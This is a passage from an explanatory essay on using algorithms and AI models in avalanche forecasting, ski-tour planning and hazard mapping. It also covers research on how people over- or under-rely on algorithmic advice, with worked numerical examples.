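Switzerland has unusually many stations and observers, so the results may not carry over to places with fewer. Services in Canada and France also use snowpack models in their daily forecasting, and a French chain of models has been in operation for many years. Techel told Hartl that colleagues in Canada, Norway and Tyrol regard models as a great opportunity, though much work remains to put them into practice. Until recently, researchers mostly checked such models against forecasters' judgements. Techel and colleagues point out that when the two disagree, it is often unclear which was wrong.

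Two studies in 2026 tested models against observed avalanches. One of them, a preprint by Schweizer, Reuter and colleagues, compared traditional measures of snow stability, which come from physical calculations, with AI-based ones. The two kinds performed about equally well, and combining them gave the most reliable forecasts. It seems a physical formula and a machine-learning model can complement each other much as a person and a model can, so a service that wants a second opinion with different errors doesn't necessarily need a person to provide it.

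*Data-driven Prediction of Satellite-observed Avalanche Activity from Snowpack Simulations* (2026) maps avalanche debris in Sentinel-1 satellite radar images of Norway and parts of Sweden. It runs SNOWPACK on weather predictions for a grid of 20 by 20 km, then trains a model to predict the avalanche activity visible from space. Because the training doesn't rely on forecasters' danger levels or on sightings from the valley, the model can't reproduce forecasters' caution or observers' delays.

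The model followed the broad changes in avalanche activity across regions and over time, but its predictions were too smooth and underestimated activity on the most active days, when a road official most needs a warning. The researchers had trained the model only once and had not yet tested it on a winter that wasn't used to develop it, so it is too early to compare it with a forecaster.

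## What can algorithms contribute to planning trips, terrain and land use?

Danger levels describe whole regions, but someone planning a ski tour, a day's guiding or a new house needs to know about particular slopes. An algorithm can get closer to slope-level information by combining the forecast, or an assumed snowfall, with a detailed terrain map. Schmudlach (2016) traces the idea to the 1990s.

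### Rating ten thousand ski tours

Skitourenguru is a website that rates the avalanche risk of about 10,000 ski tours across the Alps. Every day it marks each route green for slight risk, orange for elevated risk or red for high risk. Schmudlach and Eisenhut report in *A Routing Algorithm for Backcountry Ski Tours* that users click on around 40,000 routes a day at the height of winter.

According to DAV Panorama (2025), the magazine of the German Alpine Club, the program rates each section of a route using slope steepness, the danger level from the public forecast, and the core zone, meaning the elevations and slope directions that the forecast describes as most dangerous. The rating depends on how far the section is from the core zone's elevation limit and how much its slope direction overlaps with the zone, whereas the one-level rule lowers the danger abruptly at the zone's edge.

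The difficult part is deciding how much each of these factors should count. Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk*, point out that older planning rules relied mainly on accident data. Accident data alone can mislead because they don't show how often people ski in each situation. Suppose 60% of accidents happen on north-facing slopes at level 3 and 10% on north-facing slopes at level 4, but skiers make 40% of their slope crossings in the first situation and only 1% in the second. A skier needs to know the risk per crossing. As with Techel and colleagues' event ratio, we can compare situations by dividing one share by another, here the share of accidents by the share of crossings. This gives 1.5 at level 3 and 10 at level 4, so a single crossing is nearly seven times as dangerous at level 4.

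Skitourenguru's Quantitative Reduction Method applies this idea to records of accidents and of tours without accidents. It reduces the terrain to one number and the forecast conditions to another, then calculates a risk for each combination. Degraeuwe, Schmudlach and colleagues (2024) used the same data to develop *SLABS*, an improved method for dry slab avalanches that skiers trigger themselves, the main danger on ski tours. They describe it as the first such method derived entirely from statistics.

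The records of uneventful tours have a selection problem like the one in the bail data. The skiers presumably looked at each slope when they reached it and turned back from some. The calculated risk therefore applies to people who plan a tour and also use their judgement on the way. If skiers followed the colours without looking at the snow, a green route could be more dangerous than calculated.

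### What the German Alpine Club tested

The club's safety researchers compared Skitourenguru with assessments that mountain guides had made for an earlier study in two touring areas in Tyrol. The guides had listed 190 places on popular tours where the slope was at least 30 degrees, roughly the angle at which slab avalanches become likely, or where an avalanche from such a slope could reach. On nine days, they assessed those that skiers would probably cross. They first applied the SnowCard, the club's planning rule, then refined the result using what they knew about the terrain and snow.

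This produced 565 assessments. Naturfreunde Österreich's *Tagungsband des 6. internationalen Lawinensymposiums* (2025), a volume of conference proceedings, reports that Skitourenguru's developer calculated the program's ratings for the same places and days. He used the Quantitative Reduction Method, so the study doesn't directly test SLABS.

The guides had identified 44 clear danger spots. Skitourenguru showed an elevated or high risk at 36 of them and green at the other eight (18%). With so few cases, the true share shown as green could plausibly be between about 10% and 32%. The club's researchers concluded that the program does not systematically overlook dangerous places.

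Ordinary skiers seem to overlook more. The mountaineering magazine bergundsteigen (2024) reports that groups interviewed in the same two areas and at a freeride site usually chose feasible tours but missed more than half of the relevant danger spots. The two figures come from different comparisons, so we can't subtract one from the other. Still, they suggest that many groups would plan better if they used the program's ratings instead of their own.

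The researchers also concluded that Skitourenguru allows more slopes than the SnowCard at danger level 3. This may be true, but their test can show only that the SnowCard reacts more strongly to level 3, not how many slopes each method would rule out. They rescaled the ratings from each method to have the same average and spread before comparing them, so a method that rated every slope one step too low would look the same as a correct one.

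Even if the SnowCard is stricter, it may not protect more people, because few use such methods, according to DAV Panorama. The magazine cites an estimate that skiers could prevent 84% of avalanche accidents by avoiding every slope the SnowCard marks orange or red. The estimate leaves out how many harmless tours they would have to give up, and a method can prevent more accidents simply by ruling out more tours.

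The more acute the guides considered the avalanche problem at a particular place, the more Skitourenguru's rating tended to fall below theirs, with a correlation of about −0.29. An avalanche problem is a type of instability, such as fresh snow that the wind has packed into slabs. The program works from the regional forecast and can't detect what the wind has done to one slope. But the guides presumably took the acuteness of the problem into account in their own ratings, so some gap would appear even if they were exaggerating the danger. The correlation shows that the program lacks something the guides used, but not that the guides were right.

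All of these comparisons treat the guides' judgement as the standard. No one checked whether avalanches happened more often at the places the guides considered dangerous. The German, Austrian and South Tyrolean alpine clubs also help fund Skitourenguru. That is a reason to want an independent study, though it doesn't invalidate this one, which was unflattering to the club's own SnowCard. *Less risk off-piste*, from save.ch, reported that the study had shown the program's assessments to be reliable, but the study measured only how closely they agreed with the guides'.

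### Choosing a tour and judging a slope

DAV Panorama describes two cases in which Skitourenguru and the guides disagreed. In one, skiers cross a short south-east-facing slope of 30 to 35 degrees near the summit of the Tschachaun. The danger level was 3 because of wind-drifted snow. Skitourenguru showed green, probably because the slope faced away from the core zone and was not very steep. The guide rated an avalanche as moderately likely and recommended crossing one at a time. The researchers suspect he allowed for snow the wind might have blown over the nearby ridge.

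In the other case, the route to the Pallspitze ran along a valley floor below a large face steeper than 40 degrees. The danger level was again 3, and Skitourenguru showed a fairly high risk. The guides saw that the new snow had settled and thought it unlikely to slide without a trigger, so they considered it acceptable for a group to pass together.

In both cases, the guides had information that nobody planning at home could have had. The program has clear advantages at home, where the task is to choose a few sensible tours from hundreds. It can compare the forecast with every section of every route, which no skier would do by hand. Mistakes at this stage are also easier to correct, because a skier can pick another tour after wrongly rejecting one and can still turn back after wrongly accepting one.

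This works only if skiers assess the slope when they arrive and still know how to. Schmudlach and Eisenhut describe Skitourenguru as a supplementary source. When users draw their own route, they have to enter the avalanche forecast by hand, partly so that they read it. The program then moves the route to more suitable terrain, using a map that assigns every 10-metre square a penalty for skiing across it, and calculates the risk along the new route.

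Drawing a route is useful practice in itself. Harvey, Hänni and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Crux Detection for Planning Backcountry Tours in Avalanche Terrain*, recommend it even though they have built a program that finds the critical places. Schmudlach and Eisenhut suggest that students on avalanche courses draw a route and assess it by hand before they use Skitourenguru, then discuss how their assessment differs from the program's.

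A colour on a map can also look more exact than it is. The club's researchers found that moving a route slightly could change the rating or the length of a risky section, and skiers rarely follow a line to the metre. They recommend rating a corridor around the route so that skiers could see whether the safe line has room for a detour around a fallen tree.

### Predicting what guides will decide

Professional guides know their terrain far better than most tourers, so an algorithm has to offer them something different from what it offers tourers. At Canadian Mountain Holidays' Galena Lodge in British Columbia, guides take guests by helicopter to nearly 300 named ski runs. Each morning the guides agree on a run list. Green runs are open for guiding, red runs are closed, and black runs are ones the guides are not considering, perhaps because they have too little snow or are too far away. During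 the day the guides choose among the green runs, and each guide chooses a line down the slope.

Sykes, Haegeli and colleagues (2025), in *Development of operational decision support tools for mechanized ski guiding*, built three models of the morning decision. They used seven winters of codes for 192 runs, along with terrain data, snowfall, the guides' hazard ratings, and practical factors such as flight distance. The models predict whether each run will open, close, or stay green, red or black.

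The first model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors that influence one another, with probabilities calculated from the data. Roger Atkins, an experienced guide, helped decide which factors to connect. The second is a random forest, which takes a vote among 500 decision trees. The third, extreme gradient boosting, builds trees one after another so that each corrects errors made by the previous ones.

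Sykes and colleagues tested the models on codes they had not used for training, about 27,000 for the network and 21,000 for each of the others. The table also includes two simple rules for comparison. The first always predicts the most common outcome, that a green run stays green. The second copies the previous day's code, which the guides left unchanged in about 89% to 90% of cases.

| Method | Agreement with guides | Closings predicted | Openings predicted |
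|---|---|---|---|
| Always "stays green" | 57% to 59% | none | none |
| Copy yesterday's code | about 89% to 90% | none | none |
| Bayesian network | 84.6% | 27.8% | 24.4% |
| Random forest | 91.9% | 70.5% | 50.2% |
| Extreme gradient boosting | 93.3% | 72.0% | 56.8% |

The Bayesian network agreed with the guides less often than reusing the previous day's list would have, though much more often than a constant guess. The best model disagreed with them about a third less often than the previous day's list did. The previous day's code was by far the most important input to both tree-based models.

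The last two columns are more informative, because a guide has no use for a program that repeats yesterday's list. The best model predicted 72% of closings. It missed the other 28%, so a guide who relied on it would not have learned that colleagues had closed those runs under the same conditions.

Overall agreement can even fall as a model becomes more useful. Sykes and colleagues had the network predict an opening or closing whenever its probability reached 25%, even if another outcome was more likely. The network then identified 40.5% of closings, but its overall agreement fell to 81.7%. A lodge that cared more about missed closings than false alarms would probably prefer this version.

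The tree-based models also received the guiding team's "strategic mindset" for the day, such as "stepping out" into more terrain or "stepping back" from it. A team that has decided to step back has already partly decided to close runs, so the results don't show how well these models would perform without the guides' input.

The test may also have been easier than real use. On any morning, the guides coded many runs in the same weather. If some of those codes were in the training data and others in the test data, a model could have learned how cautious the team was that day. A test on a whole winter left out of the training data would rule this out.

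### Agreement is not safety

Like the Swiss danger-level model, the Galena models can reproduce mistakes in the human judgements they were trained on. Suppose the guides have opened a run below an unstable ridge every morning for seven winters without incident. A model trained on their codes will also classify the run as open. Its perfect agreement with the guides doesn't show whether the ridge will collapse on guests next winter.

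Sykes and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain mistakes and bad habits, and that it is difficult or impossible to tell whether past decisions were correct. When a reviewer asked whether anyone can know who is right, Sykes, Haegeli and colleagues (2024) called this an excellent point in *Response to reviewer comments*. If the guides close a run and nobody skis it, no one learns whether a guest would have triggered an avalanche.

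Accidents are also too rare to show whether a lodge's guides or a model judge runs better. In Canadian helicopter and snowcat skiing, avalanches kill about one person per 100,000 skier days, so a lodge with 5,000 skier days each winter would expect about one avalanche death in 20 years. The lodge might learn more by counting all avalanches on each run, including those that hurt nobody, and checking whether they were more common on runs that the guides or the model had marked for closure.

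Skitourenguru's developers trained it on accidents, so it can in principle identify dangers that experts underestimate, but its risk estimates are rough because accidents are few. Sykes and colleagues built the Galena models from tens of thousands of guiding decisions, enough to model those decisions in detail, but the models can't reveal an error shared by the whole guiding team without outside information. Evaluations of both programs have measured agreement with experts, which is the natural test for the Galena models but not for Skitourenguru.

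A model that imitates the guides can still be useful. Sykes and colleagues suggest that guides finish their list before looking at the model's predictions. If the guides have opened a run they would usually close in such conditions, they can ask whether they know something new or have overlooked something. A new guide could use the model to learn how the team usually decides. But if the guides saw the predictions before their meeting, they might start from those and discuss the runs less critically.

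The people deciding which runs to open would often have good reasons to depart from the model. Safety teams at Galena visit runs to examine the snow before opening them, but the researchers had no reliable record of when these visits took place. This may be one reason why the models predicted openings less well than closings. The most important factor in closings, after the run's code from the previous day, was new snow in the past 24 hours, which the lodge measures every day. Reopening depends more on what somebody finds at the run.

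### From simulated avalanches to hazard maps

Some of the terrain data in the Galena models came from simulated avalanches. A program first identified 111,937 areas where an avalanche could start, based on the slope's steepness, shape, direction, roughness and forest cover. RAMMS, a physical simulation, then released a slab of snow from each area and calculated how far, fast and deep the snow would flow and how much pressure it would exert. The researchers simulated slabs half a metre and one metre thick, depths they chose after talking to local guides.

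This approach is adapted from work on regional hazard maps, and land-use planners need much the same information. The distance an avalanche travels determines which plots it could hit, and its pressure determines which buildings could withstand it. Planners can combine many simulations to map the exposed land, then decide where to forbid building or require stronger walls.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In a much simpler model than RAMMS, the avalanche is a block that slides with constant friction. It stops when friction has used up the energy gained in the fall. If the block has mass m, falls a height H and travels a horizontal distance L, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then

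m·g·H = μ·m·g·L, so L = H/μ

where μ is the friction coefficient. After a fall of 800 metres, the block travels 2,000 metres if μ is 0.40 but almost 2,290 metres if μ is 0.35. There could be a row of houses in the extra 290 metres. RAMMS represents the flow and the terrain in far more detail, but somebody still has to choose the friction and the amount of snow.

Planners also have to decide how rare an avalanche to plan for. An avalanche that happens on average once in 100 years has about a 39% chance of happening at least once in the next 50 years. For a 300-year avalanche, the chance is about 15%. A simulation can estimate how far each would reach, but deciding which risk people should have to live with is a value judgement.

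An expert can test the simulation's assumptions against evidence from the valley. If old records or damaged trees show that an avalanche once went beyond the simulated boundary, the simulation needs correcting. The expert may also know that a storm has destroyed a forest that the terrain data still include. Even a short visit can reveal a new dam or a gully that the elevation model has smoothed away.

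The right correction also depends on the purpose of the map. Swiss researchers who use RAMMS to map terrain for ski tourers found that some of their simulated avalanches travelled further than the ones skiers typically trigger, and revised the maps. Somebody planning a school on the valley floor would want the map to include larger avalanches, even if that made it too cautious for skiers.

The case for automation is strong in land-use planning. No expert could calculate the paths of more than 100,000 avalanches by hand, and people drawing boundaries by eye would probably treat similar slopes differently. Experts also have time to build their knowledge into the model, which they don't have when a plough driver calls at five in the morning. The simulation can do the calculations while people choose its assumptions and check its results.

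Such a map shows the official responsible for the road which stretch a one-metre slab would reach. But it can't show whether the slab will release this morning, so she still needs the forecast and the driver's call.

### The expert on the screen

A detailed map can inspire more confidence than its data justify. Hartmann and Smith (2026), in *From Human Factors to Human-Technology Factors*, call this a "digital expert halo". The term extends an older idea in avalanche education, the "expert halo", in which a group follows someone who seems knowledgeable without questioning their judgement. Precise numbers and smooth colours on a screen can have the same effect. The problem overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it.

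One of their examples is a 2019 accident involving a group from the Silverton Avalanche School in Colorado. The group used a map with slope-angle shading to find a descent that appeared to be less steep than 30 degrees, but the slope actually measured 32 to 34 degrees. An error of a few degrees would hardly matter on most maps, but skiers use 30 degrees as a limit to avoid avalanches.

In the 2025 accident on Radio Tower Peak, a group consulted mapping apps and chose what looked like a gentle traverse below steeper ground. The investigators noted that many of these maps use elevation data with a 10-metre grid, which can miss a cliff smaller than one grid square. Avalanches from above can also reach gentle slopes, so even perfectly accurate slope shading along the route would not have been enough.

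An elevation grid can hide steep ground. Suppose a slope covers 10 metres of horizontal distance, with the first half at 38 degrees and the second half at 18 degrees. A map based only on the height at each end will give an angle of about 29 degrees. The whole slope then appears to be below 30 degrees, although half of it is steep enough for a slab avalanche. Skitourenguru uses elevation data with a 5-metre grid, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

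Hartmann and Smith are also wary of apps that reduce complicated conditions to red and green. Users may read green as permission to go, although it means only that the calculated risk is low. Skitourenguru uses these colours, and the guides would have wanted skiers to take care at the eight danger spots where it showed green.

The same technology can also correct human mistakes, such as trusting experience too much. Hartmann and Smith cite an avalanche educator who added slope shading to a map of a familiar tour commonly considered safe. The shading showed that the usual route passed below several avalanche paths and possibly through some of them.

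Hartmann and Smith list 16 such effects, some good and some bad, and say that many of the links are suggestive and that research has not shown them to be causal. Some attempts to find causal links have failed. The two accidents show that people can rely on a wrong map, but not how often this happens or whether the groups would have chosen a safer slope without the map. Like the old planning rules, this evidence is weak because it comes from accidents, without a count of uneventful tours. To find out whether slope shading makes skiing safer, researchers would also need to know how many groups used it and came home safely, and how groups without it fared on similar terrain.

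## Why do people misuse good advice, and what helps?

The Colorado group trusted a map that was wrong, while the clinicians in the knee-scan study often rejected correct advice. Researchers call following wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting correct advice *under-reliance*. The same person can do both.

An invented record of 100 mornings shows the effect of each error. Each morning, an official first judges whether an avalanche will reach the road, then sees a program's forecast. Both are right on 58 mornings and both are wrong on 8. Only the program is right on 22, and only the official is right on 12. The program is therefore right on 80 mornings in total, and her first view is right on 70. When they agree, she keeps her answer.

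| How the official treats the program | Wrong advice she follows (of 12) | Right advice she rejects (of 22) | Mornings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 12 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows it too readily | 11 | 3 | 78 |
| Rejects it too readily | 3 | 14 | 75 |
| Never follows it | 0 | 22 | 70 |
| Chooses fairly well | 4 | 5 | 83 |

The best possible result is 92, and each error of either kind lowers it by one morning. The official must make fewer than 12 errors to beat the program. Over-reliance alone can't take the result below 80, because someone who follows all the advice matches the program. But the official who follows it too readily corrects only one of the 12 mistakes her own view would have corrected, so three needless rejections bring her result down to 78, below the program's 80.

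Professionals both reject correct advice and follow wrong advice, but at very different rates. In the knee data that Campagner and colleagues analysed, when a radiologist's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, the radiologist rejected the AI's diagnosis 84% of the time. When the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong, the radiologist switched to the AI's diagnosis only 9% of the time. Endoscopists examining bowel lesions trusted the AI more. In the same two situations, they rejected correct advice 23% of the time and followed wrong advice 36% of the time. In the other five data sets, rejecting correct advice was the more common error, as in the knee data. A service that guards only against staff trusting the AI too much may therefore overlook the more common error.

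### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can make a bad prediction worse than no prediction. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which people used AI predictions to judge whether patients were heading for a medical emergency. More accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, even when people also saw explanatory data that did not support the prediction. A score can fall that far only if it can go below zero, as it might if people became more worried about stable patients than about deteriorating ones. If the AI is rarely that wrong, averaging performance over all patients will hide the problem.

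Trust has benefits too. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports an experiment in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated facial recognition system. Those who said they trusted the system improved more with its help than those who did not, but they also seemed to accept more of its errors. On average, neither group was as accurate as the system alone. Persuading the sceptics to trust the system more might have made them more accurate overall, but they might also have corrected fewer of its mistakes.

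*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) summarises two studies in which people often relied on recommendations appropriately when a decision was easy, but far too much when it was difficult. Someone who is unsure learns little about the case from a bare recommendation, so she has no good way to tell whether it is wrong.

### Rejecting right advice

Other evidence suggests that people rely too little on an aid when a task is difficult. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants tried to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid. With the aid, they consistently did worse than they would have using the best possible strategy. The gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because participants did not increase their reliance on the aid enough as it became more useful.

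These findings are compatible because they are based on different standards. Suppose an official who can only guess works with an algorithm that is right 90% of the time. She should always follow it, because no other policy would do better. She will then follow all of its wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance in hindsight. If she instead follows it in a random three-quarters of cases and guesses in the rest, her accuracy drops from 90% to 80%. She is then relying on it too little, even though she still follows most of its wrong advice. So the number of wrong recommendations someone follows doesn't show whether she should trust the algorithm less.

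In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes what people do to reliable systems with the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it. Vaccaro and colleagues found this shortfall where the AI was stronger than the person. The article also cites a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey on why highly reliable decision aids often lead to suboptimal performance. The problem is older than current AI. Rieger and Manzey (2020) described it as common in introducing two experiments on luggage screening under time pressure.

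Overruling a program on a random half of disagreements does more harm when the program is more reliable. If an official is right on 70% of mornings, the program is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 38 mornings in 100. If she overrules the program on a random half of those, the service will be right on 75 mornings, 5 fewer than with the program alone. If the program is right on 95% of mornings, they will disagree on 32. Overruling it on half of those means she overrules it less often than before, but the service will be right on over 12 fewer mornings than with the program alone.

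In-Mind's article gives three likely reasons why people overrule good AI systems. The person responsible for a decision wants to contribute something, and merely approving the AI's recommendation feels wrong. People also underestimate how accurate these systems are, even after seeing the statistics, and they are more willing to dismiss advice from an AI than identical advice from a person. Nobody seems to know how much each reason matters. The three reasons also suggest different remedies, since better statistics won't help an official who overrules the AI to feel useful.

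### First impressions, weak spots and lost practice

*Anchoring* means adjusting too little from an initial estimate. An official who sees the program's estimate of 20% before she thinks about the plough driver's call might move only to 25%, even though the call justifies 50%. But if she settles on 50% before seeing the program's estimate, she may barely react to it. The knee radiologists' behaviour looks like anchoring on their own view, because they diagnosed each case before seeing the AI's answer and then usually kept their diagnosis.

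*Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made decisions as events unfolded while they watched the output of a decision aid. They mostly made up their minds in the first stage, and using the aid typically slowed their decisions. They largely followed sensible rules for using it, but based their decisions on their beliefs about its accuracy, which were sometimes wrong.

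Someone who knows an algorithm's average accuracy may not know when it fails. If the Swiss danger-level model lowers its rating too quickly when there is an old weak layer in the snowpack, a forecaster who knows this can distrust it on those days and still use it in storms. A newcomer who knows only that the model matched the published forecast about 70% of the time has no reason to distrust it more on one day than another. Learning when a model fails takes many cases with known outcomes, which are scarce for large avalanches.

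People who stop practising may also lose the skill they need to correct an algorithm. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* compares the difficulty of staying engaged with ready-made recommendations to that of supervising automation, which Bainbridge described in 1983. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* provides some related evidence from an experiment on decisions in a changing situation. People did better with an automated aid than without one, but worse than the aid alone. When the researchers suddenly withdrew the aid, participants showed little sign of having learned to do the task themselves, although they'd had attention to spare while using it.

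This is evidence that people failed to gain a skill, not that experts lost one. A laboratory task can't show how ten winters of working with a model would affect a forecaster's skill. For a warning service, failing to gain the skill may be the more urgent problem, because its next recruits, unlike its experienced staff, will learn to forecast when good models already exist.

### Judging before seeing the advice

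Asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the algorithm's should prevent them from anchoring on its answer. It also gives the service a record of both judgements, which it needs to find out whether the person or the algorithm tends to be right when they differ.

All seven clinical studies used this procedure, and in four of them the clinicians were still less accurate than the AI. The participants were professionals, ranging from 7 orthopaedists in the smallest study to 274 medical staff in a set of three endoscopy studies. However, they assessed previously collected images, heart traces and short videos, so their answers presumably affected nobody's treatment. In five of the seven studies, the AI was simulated.

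Campagner and colleagues analysed only decisions made in this order, so their data don't show whether the procedure helped. It may have protected clinicians from wrong advice but also made them less willing to accept correct advice. In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis in only 9% to 15% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, but kept a wrong one in 59% to 84% of the cases where the AI could have corrected it.

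The Swiss avalanche forecasters also write their drafts separately, but a fixed rule then combines these with the model's draft. The model's draft can therefore affect the starting point for the discussion even if no forecaster will change her mind. For professionals who hold on to their first judgement, such a rule is probably a better safeguard than showing them the advice afterwards.

### Confidence that tracks correctness

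An algorithm could also help people by indicating when it is likely to be wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much this matters. They recruited 110 people online to watch three-second animations of coloured dots and pick the most common of four colours. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could then change their own answer.

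The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, which they call *metacognitive sensitivity*. They measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence gives no information about correctness, and 1 would mean perfect separation.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
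|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People with the AI did about as well as the AI alone when its confidence scores were uninformative, and beat it by 12 percentage points when the scores were most informative. An AI that was right only 55% of the time but had very informative confidence scores helped people more than three of the four more accurate AIs did.

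The 78% accuracy people achieved with the AI that was right 66% of the time is close to the best anyone could have done. If they had recognised every wrong answer from the AI and replaced it with their own, they would have been right in the 66% of cases where the AI was right and, assuming independent errors, in about 53% of the remaining 34%, which makes 84% in total. For the 55% AI, the same calculation gives 81%.

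The participants were lay people paid $6, and nothing depended on their answers about the dots. They also saw the correct answer after each of their 100 trials, so they could quickly learn how far to trust the AI's confidence. An official making decisions about a road gets much less feedback. If explosives have already cleared the slope, the official never finds out whether an avalanche would have hit a bus that morning.

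In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and still became less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Informative confidence estimates are therefore not enough if people don't use them properly. One suggestion, from In-Mind's article, is to replace percentages with categories such as "low", "medium" and "high", because people often struggle to combine probabilities with their own judgement.

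Like the forecaster who said 5% every morning, an AI can be well calibrated even if its confidence is uninformative. Engineers can often correct poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but making the AI's confidence more informative usually requires changing the model or its training. Before showing forecasters the danger-level model's confidence, a warning service could check whether the model is right more often when it gives one level 90% than when it splits two levels 60 to 40.

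### Explanations

There is only weak evidence that explanations help people judge an algorithm's advice. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* varied how transparent the aid was and found no significant difference in any measure of performance. The paper suggests that transparency may be less useful in fast-changing situations that already demand a lot of attention. This result comes from a single laboratory task, so it doesn't rule out benefits for people with more time, such as a forecaster who has an hour to think.

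The explanatory data in the Ohio State experiment did not protect people from the worst predictions either, even though it gave them grounds for doubt. Campagner and colleagues, citing research, warn that explanations can make people more deferential by being persuasive. They recommend giving users information about how reliable a particular output is, or alternative hypotheses to consider.

Explanations probably help experts most when experts can check them against their own knowledge or other records. Techel can judge whether the simulated snow layers behind a model's output are plausible by comparing them with what he knows about the snowpack. The child-protection workers who resisted faulty scores could look up the family's history. A map of which pixels influenced an AI's diagnosis is much harder for a radiologist to check, because she may not know which pixels should have mattered.

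### Dividing the cases

One way to prevent people from misusing advice is to divide the decisions between them and the algorithm, so that they receive no advice. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, CoMatch, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*. It decides the cases it is most confident about and leaves the rest to a person. They tested it with 800 people recruited online, who assigned patients to appointments in a fictional hospital. Each task had 20 patients and ten time slots with two places each, and the aim was to get as many patients as possible to attend.

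CoMatch first placed some patients, and participants then had two minutes to place the others without seeing its choices. Participants saw accurate scores for how likely each patient was to attend at each time. The researchers made CoMatch's scores less accurate to represent situations in which people know more than the algorithm.

Participants placed between 5 and 20 of the 20 patients, and the algorithm placed the rest. The average result was best when participants placed 18 and the algorithm placed two, and it was better than either people or the algorithm achieved alone. The best number for the top 40% of participants was 20, meaning no algorithm at all. It was 15 for the middle fifth and 18 for the bottom 40%.

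Some of the benefit may have come from saving time. If a participant had not finished after two minutes, the researchers placed the remaining patients at random when they calculated the results. Having the algorithm place two patients could have improved the outcome even if it placed them badly. An avalanche service might benefit in the same way on a busy morning, but that would be a reason to get help with the workload rather than to trust the algorithm's judgement.

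The participants were lay people assessing fictional patients for £2, plus £8 for the top 4%. For professionals, the best evidence is still the calculation by Agarwal and colleagues, which favoured giving most X-rays to either the AI or a radiologist. Dividing the cases also depends on the algorithm's confidence being well founded, because an algorithm that was confident but wrong would keep the cases that someone ought to check. If a program handled all the easy mornings, the official would also get less practice for the difficult ones.

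### Narrowing the options

In the wildfire game tested by Straitouri and colleagues, players could choose only from burning tiles that the AI agent scored within a set margin of the best one. Scores ran from 0 for the worst tile to 1 for the best, and players did best when the margin was about 0.1, which removed many options but still left them some to choose from.

A system tuned this way should do at least as well on average as either the person or the agent alone, because the researchers can give the person complete freedom or none if nothing in between works better. CoMatch has a similar guarantee, since it can leave all of the patients or none of them to the person. In both cases, someone needs enough data to find the best setting, and that setting may stop being the best when the people or the algorithm change.

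The players were again lay people recruited online, and the only stakes were a cartoon forest of 100 tiles and a bonus for high scores. The agent also saw the same forest as the players, whereas a road official may know something her program doesn't. The program might offer only "leave open" and "close for two hours" on a morning when a plough driver's call justifies closing the road all day. If the official can't choose outside that set, she can't act on the call.

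Straitouri and colleagues used the same margin in every situation and think varying it could improve results. A road service could widen the set when the program was uncertain, or when a report arrived that the program had not used. The researchers also say that high-stakes uses would need safety and fairness considerations beyond the average score they maximised.

### What the remedies concede

People who favour replacing human judgement can reply that CoMatch and the wildfire system work by taking decisions away from people. The systems' designers present this as an advantage because users don't need to know when to overrule the algorithm. But the usual argument for using algorithms as support assumes that people know this often enough to be useful. If accuracy improves when a system removes most of a person's options, that assumption was wrong for the removed options, and the case for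 automation is partly right.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formalises this reply with a model of people who ignore how much their own information overlaps with the AI's, like an official who counts the same wind reading twice. Once the AI is accurate enough, it does better alone than with such a person involved. If the overlap is moderate, the AI has to be more accurate than the person by some margin before this happens. If the overlap is severe, the two together never outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, so replacing the person is best as soon as the AI is more accurate.

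In the same model, someone who combined the information perfectly would always improve the estimate, however good the AI was. Whether the result supports replacing people therefore depends on whether training or better design can stop them from making this mistake. A service shouldn't keep a person involved in making the estimate merely because an ideal person would improve it.

In-Mind's article argues against removing people partly because that would limit performance to the AI's level and give up the chance that people and AI could do better together. This objection is weak where people currently make performance worse than the AI's alone, because the chance of future improvement has to be weighed against errors an agency could avoid now.

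Still, the results from the two systems do not justify removing people altogether. At the best setting, the players scored about 2% more than the agent alone, and when people had better information, CoMatch left nearly all the patients to them. The remedies imply that an official's freedom to decide should depend on what she adds. A road service could let her go outside the program's options whenever she can name a fact it lacks, such as the driver's call, and require her to record that fact. After a few winters, the service could check whether these exceptions had corrected more errors than they caused.

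## Which parts of the decision are value judgements?

Sometimes an official overrules the program because she thinks the road should close at a lower level of danger, even though she has no information that the program lacks. She has no fact to record as her reason, and the outcomes can't show whether she was right, however many winters are observed.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose closing the road costs C, whether or not an avalanche comes, and prevents a loss of L if one does. If the probability of an avalanche is p, leaving the road open costs p × L on average. Closing is therefore the cheaper choice when

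p × L > C, or p > C/L

So C/L is the decision threshold. *GenCast* (2023), a paper about an AI weather model, uses this rule to work out what forecasts are worth to different users and credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

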